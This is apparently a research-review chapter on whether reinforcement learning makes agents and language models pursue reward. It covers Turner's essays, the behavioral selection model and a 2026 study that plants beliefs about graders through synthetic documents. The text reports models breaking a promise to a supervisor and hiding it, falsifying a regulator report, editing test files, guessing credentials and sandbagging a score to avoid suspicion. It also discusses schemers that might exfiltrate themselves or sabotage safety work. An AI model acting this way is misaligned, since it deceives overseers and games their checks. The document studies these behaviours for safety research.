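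Language models learn in much the same way. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) notes that developers most often use policy-gradient methods for this stage of training. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares three of them, PPO, GRPO and RLOO, which differ in how they estimate how much better than average an action was. GRPO, for instance, compares a model's answer with its other answers to the same question. If a grader gives one score to a whole answer, the simplest form of REINFORCE applies that score to every token in it, so a pointless remark in a correct answer gets the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. The effects on pointless remarks tend to cancel out over many answers, but any one update doesn't distinguish such remarks from useful steps.

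### What the policy receives

When training ends, developers freeze the weights, so there are no more updates for a reward to scale. Even during training, the policy receives the reward only if the reward is included in its observations. Williams describes the reward as a signal sent to every unit of the network, but the units use it to adjust their weights after producing their outputs, and it isn't part of the input they respond to.

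The agents trained by Hughes and colleagues observe a running total of each player's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. A frozen copy of one of these agents, which no longer learns, could therefore still respond to reward if the game kept supplying those totals. A frozen co-player without this input is unaffected by the reward of 1 that the game records for an apple, although a prosocial agent would still add that reward to its own objective.

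Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares training to breeding. In the example, a breeder asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest, and repeats this until the dogs sit on command, though none ever got a biscuit. People tend instead to picture a dog that learns to sit because it wants biscuits. The breeding comparison is imperfect, because a policy-gradient method adjusts one network a little at a time. Ringer concludes that a learned goal will not be to get more reward, because the network never receives any.

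A network that knew about graders could still try to please one without ever receiving its score, just as people can pursue things they will never observe, such as the prosperity of their descendants. Ringer allows for a similar case, in which a network pursues an internal goal that closely tracks the score a human would give.

### Which habits an update strengthens

Turner illustrates his view with the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The person thinks it will be fun to see them, the pizza shop is nearby, and it is time to take out a wallet. The first bite triggers a reward in the brain, which makes these thoughts more likely in similar situations, even though none of them is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too. Turner accepts that a person could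 become a reward optimizer this way, but he expects reward to mostly strengthen thoughts about the world, because people have those thoughts whenever they act.

In November 2022 Turner corrected his account of the mechanism. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which isn't true in general. The update changes the weights in whatever direction most steeply increases the probability of an action in a given situation. Turner still thinks changes that build on what a network already represents come more easily, so an agent with a habit of running from wolves can readily learn to run from bears. The formula does not establish this claim, which is the part of the mechanism that most needs evidence.

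In Clean Up, for example, each apple made the eastbound co-player more likely to repeat the steps that led to it. A change to weights that respond to apples would have had this effect, and so would a change to weights that simply favour going east.

Turner applies the same reasoning to an agent that could reward itself. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a bin, and the AI later works out what the button does. Training has strengthened the AI's trash-related habits, so Turner sees no reason for it to want the button pressed. It also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and the AI would then put away less trash. He concedes that an AI that pressed the button by accident early in training would learn to press it again, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee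 the consequences of pressing it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the AI might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values.

### Selection, evolution and exploration

Turner argues that training favours everything that went along with reward. This is his answer to the natural objection that training favours whatever earns reward, and so should eventually favour agents that aim at reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Similarly, if an agent puts trash away in a blue room, the update does not favour the thought "putting trash away leads to reward" over the thought "putting trash away leads to blue walls", and the agent could come to think either.

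This answer depends on reward always coinciding in training with the things that usually accompany it. Suppose a grader records the wrong answer to 1 question in 100. A policy that always gives the grader's answer averages a reward of 1, while a policy that always gives the correct answer averages 0.99. Selection then slightly favours the first policy, but only if training ever produces it. Graders of real tasks make mistakes, so Turner's answer is stronger for simple games than for language models.

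Turner's second argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but people do not generally try to maximize their genetic fitness. They want food, sex, friends and children, which correlated with fitness in the past. The analogy shows that selecting for something does not always produce a system that pursues it, but it does not show how often this happens. One critic replied that many people do want thriving grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen this desire. Evolution also differs from training in that nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could hardly have made people want it.

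The third argument is that proofs that an algorithm will find an optimal policy rely on conditions real agents don't meet. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how much reward the agent can expect from each state and repeatedly updates each entry from those of neighbouring states. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, its value would spread through the table until the agent set off to find it. Real agents have no such table. They learn from what they try, and an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The proof for Q-learning in the previous section has the same limitation.

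A policy gradient is an average over episodes that the policy produces, so a reward that the policy is very unlikely to reach will probably never affect training. Suppose a bug in a game awards a million points for one exact sequence of 20 moves, and the policy gives each of those moves a probability of 0.1. Each time the agent could begin the sequence, it has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of completing it. The optimal policy for that reward function exploits the bug, but the trained policy almost certainly never discovers it. This argument applies only to rewards that the agent is very unlikely to find by chance. If exploiting the bug took two moves, the agent would find it quickly.

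### The target of the algorithm and the target of the policy

Some critics accept most of this but object to the essay's title. They argue that a learning algorithm can optimize for reward even if the policy it produces doesn't, just as evolution can select for fitness without making people want it. Williams describes the algorithm this way when he writes that the learning system's objective is to search for the weights that give the highest expected reward. He also proved that REINFORCE's average update never points away from higher expected reward. The critics suspect that most researchers would give sensible answers if asked about the algorithm and the policy separately.

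Turner reports that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio argued in a talk that trained policies would by default maximize reward, even in situations outside their training. Bengio disagreed with Turner when they discussed it, although Turner was unsure of Bengio's overall position. If Turner's report is accurate, the disagreement is partly about trained policies, and distinguishing two meanings of "target" won't resolve it alone.

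The distinction also limits how much an equilibrium can support the usual view. At an equilibrium, the learning algorithm has reached its target, but policies that do equally well in training, such as one that goes east and one that goes after apples, may pursue different goals on another map.

### Agents that plan

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that Turner's argument leaves out agents that plan. An agent is model-based if it uses a model of its environment, for instance to predict the results of its actions, and model-free if it doesn't. Gwern's main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses a network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The network learns to make these estimates from the results of games, which are the program's only reward.

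Gwern argues that such a program does optimize its reward. With enough search, it would reach the ends of games and score them by their actual results, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect its choice of moves. Game programs that search this way are known for sacrificing pieces or territory to secure a win when they are ahead, and for taking big risks when they are behind. This makes sense if the reward depends only on winning and not on the margin.

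Turner replied that AlphaZero's search relies on estimates the network learned in training, so the program may be pursuing something that correlated with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern if AlphaZero chose its moves mostly by searching directly for reward. Gwern answered that the network only makes the search faster, and that more search corrects the network's mistakes.

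Turner and Gwern are partly arguing about different things. In chess, the reward is defined as winning, so AlphaZero never has to choose between winning and getting reward, which is the choice Turner uses to identify a reward optimizer. But Gwern's example shows that a system can pursue its reward function in positions it has never encountered if its designers build that function into its planning. Counting a co-player's reward is easier to justify if the co-player plans this way, because changing the scores it gives to finished games would change its choices without any retraining.

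Another exchange concerned how a planning agent ranks the futures it predicts. Turner imagined an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and foresees that collecting a blueberry worth 100 would make it seek blueberries instead. It might avoid blueberries to protect its interest in raspberries, and then no update would ever favour them. A critic answered that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and that a model-based program such as EfficientZero would go for the blueberry. That is true of a planner that ranks futures by predicted reward, but one that ranks them by values it learned earlier could still choose the raspberries.

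In September 2023, Turner added a note to the essay restricting it to model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. In the original text, he thought the main lessons applied more generally. Gwern considers even the restricted version wrong, because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that adapts to reward on its own.

He gives the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps pulling left if someone then freezes its weights and swaps the levers. The same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as an input, with the levers swapping from time to time. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward and changes to the other one, even with its weights frozen.

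This is a good counterexample to any claim that policy gradients can't produce a policy that follows reward. But it depends on the network observing its rewards and having no other clue to which lever gives reward. A co-player without that input would have to rely on other signs, such as an apple disappearing when the co-player steps onto it, and might learn to pursue those signs instead.

Gwern also thinks that Turner's restriction leaves only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that language models do optimize reward. The class is broader than that if agents are classified by their learning algorithm, because policy-gradient methods dominate the reinforcement learning of language models. But Gwern regards language models as model-based even before this training begins. If he is right, a model-free algorithm is adjusting a network that can already predict the consequences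 of actions, and the label "model-free" is little guide to how the network will learn to use its predictions.

### Designers who select for reward

Reward can also influence an agent through the people who build it. A writer on the forum LessWrong pointed out in 2023 that researchers are trying to build systems that get as much reward as possible. They compare algorithms by how well the resulting policies score, then keep and publish the best algorithms. They also want methods that need little computing power and work on many tasks. The writer accepted a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a trained policy does not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. But because researchers had put so much effort into Dreamer, a general-purpose model-based method, the writer expected its policies to look more like reward maximizers than those of earlier experiments.

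Turner thought this human selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. His point about red objects applies here too, since researchers who compare benchmark scores can't distinguish a policy that pursues reward from one that pursues something that always accompanies reward on that benchmark. Selection is more effective when researchers test on many different tasks. A policy that only goes east will do badly on some of them, whereas a policy that pursues whatever its reward function rewards could do well on all of them if it could find out what that was.

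### Turner's later concession

In a December 2025 follow-up essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if training reinforced thoughts about reward before other goals took hold. In his view, an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, so it would have no such thoughts to reinforce. He had compared this with people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

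Before reinforcement learning begins, developers train language models to predict large amounts of text, some of which discusses reward, graders and AI systems that try to get high scores. A model may therefore already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning starts, and this training can strengthen them like any others. Turner says he didn't understand language models well enough in 2022 to see this, though he did say in his original essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when a language model goes through reinforcement learning.

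He has two further reasons for now considering reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned from their training text the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act it out once they regard themselves as clever AIs. Giving a model the priorities its developers want has also turned out to be easier than he expected, and those priorities could include reward. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one, and he stands by his claims that reward is not by definition the goal and that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings.

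Turner also distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, which he agrees is common in language models. A model that writes the expected answers to a test into its code, instead of solving the problem, may have been trying to get reward, or it may have been trying to look successful. Turner thinks the model's written reasoning doesn't establish which. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be talking loosely about doing well or repeating a phrase from texts about AI. It might also be seeking reward as a means to some other goal.

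The concession matters much less for small game-playing agents. A network that starts Clean Up with random weights hasn't been trained on text about reward, and if reward isn't among its observations, it has to learn behavior based on what it observes of apples, water and other players. The argument that Turner withdrew for language models still has some force for such a co-player.

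## The view that capable agents come to pursue reward

A language model that already knows about graders when reinforcement learning begins could learn to aim for high scores from them. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a motivation gains influence over a model if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A capable model that wants reward will tend to get it, so training should strengthen that motivation wherever it is present. But several other motivations would earn just as much reward, and the argument alone does not show which motivation a model will end up with.

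### How training selects motivations

Mallen and Shlegeris begin with cognitive patterns, their term for computations inside a network that affect its actions. One pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it detects trash nearby. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change the probabilities of many actions in many situations. Reinforcement learning scores actions and increases the influence of the patterns that made high-scoring actions more likely.

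A motivation is a pattern that makes an action more likely when the network expects the action to lead to a particular result. This definition requires about as little as Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal. It covers both a desire for power and a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network has separate parts for beliefs and motivations.

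One analysis of which motivations training favours uses a diagram of causes and effects for an AI that writes code. The AI's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In the diagram, reward determines how much influence a motivation has once developers deploy the AI, and that influence has later effects. A motivation is fit to the extent that pursuing it in training increases its influence in deployment.

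A motivation can be fit without aiming at reward. Suppose an AI wants a high number in a log file where developers keep a copy of its rewards. If the only way to raise that number is to pass more tests, the AI does so, and training strengthens the motivation. But if the AI can edit the log file, it may do that instead. Its actual reward then doesn't rise, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. A motivation's fitness therefore depends partly on what the AI can do.

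Flaws in the reward function also matter. Suppose a coding task has ten tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, and the reward model gives 2 points for confident code comments and 1 point for plain ones.

| Motivation | Tests passed | Score for comments | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code with plain comments | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Pass the tests | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Pass the tests and write confident comments | 10 | 2 | 12 |
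| Get reward | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Gain power in the long run, using reward as a means | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The AI that wants what the developers wanted, correct code with plain comments, earns the least reward. The motivations that earn 12 are examples of the three families that Mallen and Shlegeris consider maximally fit. Training on this task alone can't favour one of these motivations over the others, because they all earn the same reward.

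### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures of motives

Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads directly to it. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind. In January 2026, *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find their close relatives plausible too. One such relative cares only about how strongly training reinforces its current action. If all the reward comes at the end of an episode, as it usually does for language models, this AI behaves just like one that wants reward for the whole episode. The two can behave differently if training scores each action separately, or if it limits how much any one action changes the network, as PPO does.

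Another related kind of agent, the influence-seeker, wants to keep its influence over the deployed model and will give up reward to do so. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", truthfully offering high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker would decline because it could lose its influence by accepting. Redwood Research notes that an AI may not believe the offer, and warns that training a model until it passes such tests could replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which is harder to notice.

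It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do after training, when nobody is assigning rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest it might act as though it were still in training, because it may be unable to rule that out. Developers might also continue to train it while people use it.

Schemers have goals that influence in deployment would help them achieve. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, a stock example of an arbitrary goal, has a reason to earn reward now so that developers deploy it with its goal intact. It may also have reasons to copy itself out of the developers' computers or to do poor work on safety research. Developers might catch it doing either, so schemers could be less fit in practice than in the diagram.

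The remaining family consists of mixtures, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. An AI might want to pass tests when it writes code and to please people when it chats, with no motive that covers both. A mixture can also include fixed rules and habits. The Clean Up co-player that learned to go east fits this family, with a single habit that worked well enough on the map it trained on. Anthropic produced a more complicated example, a language model that pursued reward hacks in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

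### Priors and the variety of training

If several motivations earn the same reward, which ones a network learns depends on factors other than reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors priors, by analogy with Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and what seemed likely beforehand.

The proposed priors favour different motivations. A single motivation that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to store than a collection of narrow ones, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. Schemers could also be favoured because a huge variety of long-term goals would lead an AI to seek reward for now. One commenter replied that counting these goals proves nothing without an account of which goals networks tend to learn. A schemer also has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal, whereas a reward-seeker doesn't, and an AI acting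 on a simple habit needs even less reasoning. And if a schemer pursues reward throughout training, it may lose the unused ability to recognise when to stop, and so become a reward-seeker.

The text a model learned from before reinforcement learning also affects the motives it ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models never try some of the reward hacks that would increase their reward, and so finish training closer to the behaviour they started with. Developers can also make a model very familiar with the motives they want by describing them in its training text. Nobody has measured how strong any of these effects are, so the list gives reasons for uncertainty but no estimate of how likely each family is.

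Variety in training gives a more definite reason to expect a general motive. If a new task in the coding example adds points for programs that run quickly, an AI that wants to pass tests and write confident comments has no motive to make its program fast, while an AI that wants reward does, provided it can tell that speed earns points. If one network contains both sets of motives, the update after a fast program strengthens the desire for reward and leaves the others unchanged. Training on hundreds of different tasks repeatedly strengthens the general motive in this way. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models learning general patterns because these help with more text than a memorized passage does. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison has limits, because larger language models also memorize more of their training text.

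The argument assumes that a model can work out what an unfamiliar task rewards. A small network playing Clean Up probably can't, but a language model often can, because tests and instructions contain clues. The argument also assumes that training keeps introducing new ways of scoring. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a model could do well with a separate motive for each.

Wanting to do what the developers intend is also a motive that applies to every task, and with a perfect reward function it would earn as much reward as wanting reward itself. The case for expecting reward-seeking instead therefore relies on errors in the reward function, which Mallen and Shlegeris expect to become harder to avoid as tasks get more difficult. Developers can reduce the conflict between following instructions and earning reward by changing the training instructions to ask for whatever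 the grader actually rewards, so that a model that exploits a faulty test is doing what it was told. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Mallen and Shlegeris also describe ways their model is too simple. Developers test a model before they deploy it and may retrain or abandon one that behaves badly, so reward isn't the only selection pressure. The order of events can also matter. A model penalized for a clumsy reward hack early in training might never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. They think an advanced AI might change its own motivations by reflecting on them, which the diagram leaves out.

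### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one with the intended motives if both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, looks for the difference by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that reliably earns reward through habit does not count as reward-seeking.

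Describing the grader in the prompt would be the simplest way to change a model's beliefs, but models can recognize the description as a test. In one transcript, a model favoured the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted.

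Højmark and colleagues therefore use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents that treat some claim as true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text, as in its original training. Earlier work found that models act on beliefs acquired this way and maintain them under hostile questioning.

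Most of the invented claims are about coding style, where no option is correct. The documents describe preferences between building a Python list with a compact comprehension or an explicit loop, between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors and code that stops when one occurs. The documents never show an AI following a preference, because the model might simply imitate that behavior.

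In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about one authority at a time. This didn't work, even with models they had trained to please a known authority. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership and was then trained on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to please users could follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

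The final method sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions. If R₁ is the rate in the copy whose grader prefers comprehensions, and R₂ the rate in the copy whose grader prefers loops, then

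gap = R₁ − R₂

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 points for one that always follows users, and zero if the documents have no effect on the model's style.

A difference in percentages can be misleading when a model almost always or almost never does something, so the researchers also calculate the gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

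A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both 9 percentage points, but in log-odds they are about 2.40 and 0.36. The formula is undefined at rates of exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers estimate each rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times the model used the feature in n attempts.

Besides the grader and users, the study includes OpenAI's leadership, to represent the developer, and a fictional EU law. The researchers included the law as a comparison because they expected it to have little effect on how a model writes code. Each authority has about 4,600 documents for each preference. Testing one model on every combination requires 36 fine-tuned copies, because there are six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions.

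### Checking the method on models with known targets

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. For each version, they instructed the model to act on behalf of one authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership) and kept the attempts in which it did what that authority wanted. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained a fresh copy on the results.

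On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users also leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users. That is reasonable, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority influences it most.

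The researchers also caution that their versions may have learned only a superficial pattern, because the training set was fairly small. Such a pattern is probably easier to detect than a motive that developed over a long period of reinforcement learning.

### The results for o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different points in training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

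The pattern matters because later checkpoints might be better at absorbing documents, or might reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. Either would probably have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law as well. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations of this kind and found that none accounted for the results. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but much less certain on some others, including programming exercises in a more realistic environment.

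They also argue that differences between the sets of documents can't explain the change, because every checkpoint trained on the same sets. This is a little too strong, because a model that has spent longer in reinforcement learning may accept claims about graders more readily than claims that OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks. The model would still have become more responsive to graders, but perhaps only because it had learned more about them.

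To test honesty, the study used new documents about whether an AI should secretly break a rule to finish a task or honestly admit failure. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave the model a coding task in which it has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

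| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The model's reasoning in one transcript from the late checkpoint fits these figures. It recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, then predicted that the grader would run tests and mark an honest admission of failure as a fail. It promised not to use the tool, used it anyway and didn't tell the user. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

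The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before any of this fine-tuning, so false beliefs about the grader did not make an honest model dishonest. The other documents, which taught the model that the grader rewards honesty, produced the large change. The model then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Developers who saw only this behaviour might think that the model valued honesty, when its honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

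The result was similar in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on how often the early checkpoint falsified the figures, but a large effect on how often the late one did.

### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Redwood Research supplied two further models for the study, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which it had trained on coding problems with a reward for passing tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so the models were an independent check on their method.

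On short Python tasks that set comprehensions against loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The difference between the two models matches Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b had started to seek reward sooner and reasoned about it more openly.

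These results are hard to explain if the models had learned only to edit test files. The documents and the style of a Python list have nothing to do with that, so the cheating models seem to have acquired a more general interest in what graders want. Mallen and Shlegeris's argument predicts such an interest if a general motive helps on many tasks. But the gaps were not larger on every task. On the broken-promise task, the results for Kimi K2.5 were uncertain and partly in the opposite direction.

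### What following the grader leaves open

Most of these experiments involve coding, where models have had a lot of reinforcement learning and it is often obvious what the grader checks. The test with the falsified report is an exception, and Højmark and colleagues take it as evidence that the trend may extend beyond coding. But they say their conclusions apply only to the kinds of task they tested. The evidence for a rise over training comes from a single run of one model family. Because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, the figures don't show how often the released version of o3 would have broken the promise.

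The method also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Both would change their behaviour in the same way when their beliefs about the grader changed, so the results fit a schemer as well as a reward-seeker. The results also fit a mixture of motives that includes satisfying graders in tasks like these, but they count against a mixture in which no motive concerns graders.

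A negative result would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method was reliable, and models sometimes failed to recall the new information during a task. A small gap could therefore mean that a model's goals don't involve graders or that it didn't recall the documents. A more capable model might also detect that someone had altered its beliefs.

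### Representations of graders inside Claude

The study infers a model's interest in graders from its behaviour, but Anthropic has also looked for this interest inside its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model in May, describes both the model's written reasoning and the activity inside its network.

Early in training, the model sometimes speculated about a grader although nobody had mentioned one. When asked to add a post to a business's social media schedule, it listed what the grader "probably checks". When a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, it wondered whether the grader's clock was set to an earlier day instead of asking the user what they meant. Anthropic found no clear examples of this in the final model, but regards the early ones as a sign that the model was prioritizing appearing to succeed over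 actually succeeding.

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activity inside a network into short English descriptions, to look for thoughts about graders that the model didn't write down. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, applied the tool at 50 random points in each, and had a Claude model judge the descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, they found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its own text had mentioned. They found signs that it was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including those where the prompt did mention grading. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and doesn't treat them as precise estimates. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, but the researchers also examined only a small part of each episode and could have missed a lot.

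For its next card, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic divided its coding environments into those where a model could easily exploit the grader and those where it couldn't. Awareness of graders was more common in the first group and increased there over training. Attempts to exploit graders occurred almost only in that group. A second technique, which compares a network's activity with its activity on sentences about being graded, gave broadly similar results. Anthropic studied a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways.

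To test whether awareness of a grader affects what a model does, Anthropic suppressed the relevant activity while the model worked. The model then did less of three things that Anthropic believes its graders encouraged: describing minor decisions as judgment calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following instructions. Its reward in these environments also fell, which is direct evidence that the model earned some of its reward by representing the grader. The suppression mostly changed how the model presented its work, and its solutions to the coding problems stayed much the same.

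The model showed little awareness of graders in records of Anthropic employees using it for real work, which could mean that it behaves differently when it expects a grade. In another experiment, the researchers made training prompts look more like real requests. The three habits became less common, but awareness of graders fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits.

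Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model wrote about graders more often in coding tasks than in environments that train alignment. The rate in coding was similar to that of Claude Opus 5 on matched tasks, so there is no sign of a steady rise across models. The model's rate of cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model. The card also reports that some environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that it began guessing them in other environments too. An interest in reward could explain this, but a habit of guessing credentials would explain it equally well.

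METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI security test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

### Turner's reply

Turner distinguishes specification gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task, from reward optimization. A model that games its specification may not be pursuing the reward signal, but one that rewrote its reward function to give the highest possible number would be optimizing reward.

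Turner's main evidence that models don't do the latter is a 2024 experiment. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues put a Claude model through a series of tasks it could game, starting with ones where it could score well by telling users what they wanted to hear. At the end, they gave it access to its own reward function. By his count, the model changed the function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

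The experiment is good evidence that a model doesn't readily move from small forms of cheating to tampering with its reward. It is weaker evidence about whether models can learn to value reward, because training can strengthen tampering only if the model tries it, and this model almost never did. The model was also much less capable than those of 2026. Turner points out that the experiment tested only tampering. An AI could also choose ordinary actions because they lead to reward, and when he wrote his reply in December 2025 he knew of no reliable way to test for that.

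Højmark and colleagues' method, published seven months later, is an attempt at such a test. Their results go beyond specification gaming, because a model that cared only about finishing the task would have kept breaking its promise whatever it believed about the grader, and the late o3 checkpoint did not. But the results don't show that the checkpoint valued the reward signal. It may have been trying to do well at the task and treated the grader as the best guide to what that meant, even when OpenAI's leadership disagreed. People sometimes do this in exams, giving the answer they expect the examiner to want without caring about the mark for its own sake.

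### Turner's predictions

Turner has made two testable predictions. The first is that nobody will publish a credible case of a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets three conditions.

| Turner's condition | Results from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Offered a clear choice, the system picks reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and on varied tasks | No experiment meets this. Breaking the promise finished the task, and the choices about coding style didn't affect whether the code worked. |
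| The behaviour comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so | Højmark and colleagues' o3 results probably meet this for following the grader, which is a weaker behaviour than the one Turner describes. |
| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it | Some individual cases come close, and the models that edited their tests arguably meet it. |

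The 87% figure is above Turner's threshold but measures something else, because the grader in that experiment rewarded finishing the task and the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. A closer match is a transcript in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while other information in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number. This example was hand-picked, however, and on the researchers' wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, well short of 70%.

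The models that Redwood Research trained are the hardest case for Turner. They edited the files that determined their reward, and so got reward without solving the problem. One could call this specification gaming, since passing the tests was the specification, or tampering, since the tests were part of the system that assigned the reward. Either way, the models never had to choose between getting reward and solving the problem for no reward, and they trained only on coding.

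Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers but submitted a worse solution because it thought a perfect score would look suspicious. That looks like an attempt to deceive whoever was scoring it, but one incident doesn't show a reliable preference for reward.

Turner's second prediction is that no such system will appear under stricter conditions. A result would have to meet all three conditions above and also rule out that the model was acting out a stereotype about AI. Researchers could do this by repeating the result with a model never trained on text about AI, by removing the stereotype and finding that the behaviour remained, or by showing in some other way that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. No result from 2026 does any of these. The growing gap in o3 suggests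 that reinforcement learning played a part, but the model had been trained on text about graders and reward-seeking AIs before reinforcement learning began.

As of December 2026, neither prediction has failed. Researchers could test the first directly by offering a model a choice between a solved task and control of its own reward, and repeating the offer on many kinds of task. The result would be informative only if the model believed the offer.

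## Whether agents keep pursuing what they were rewarded for

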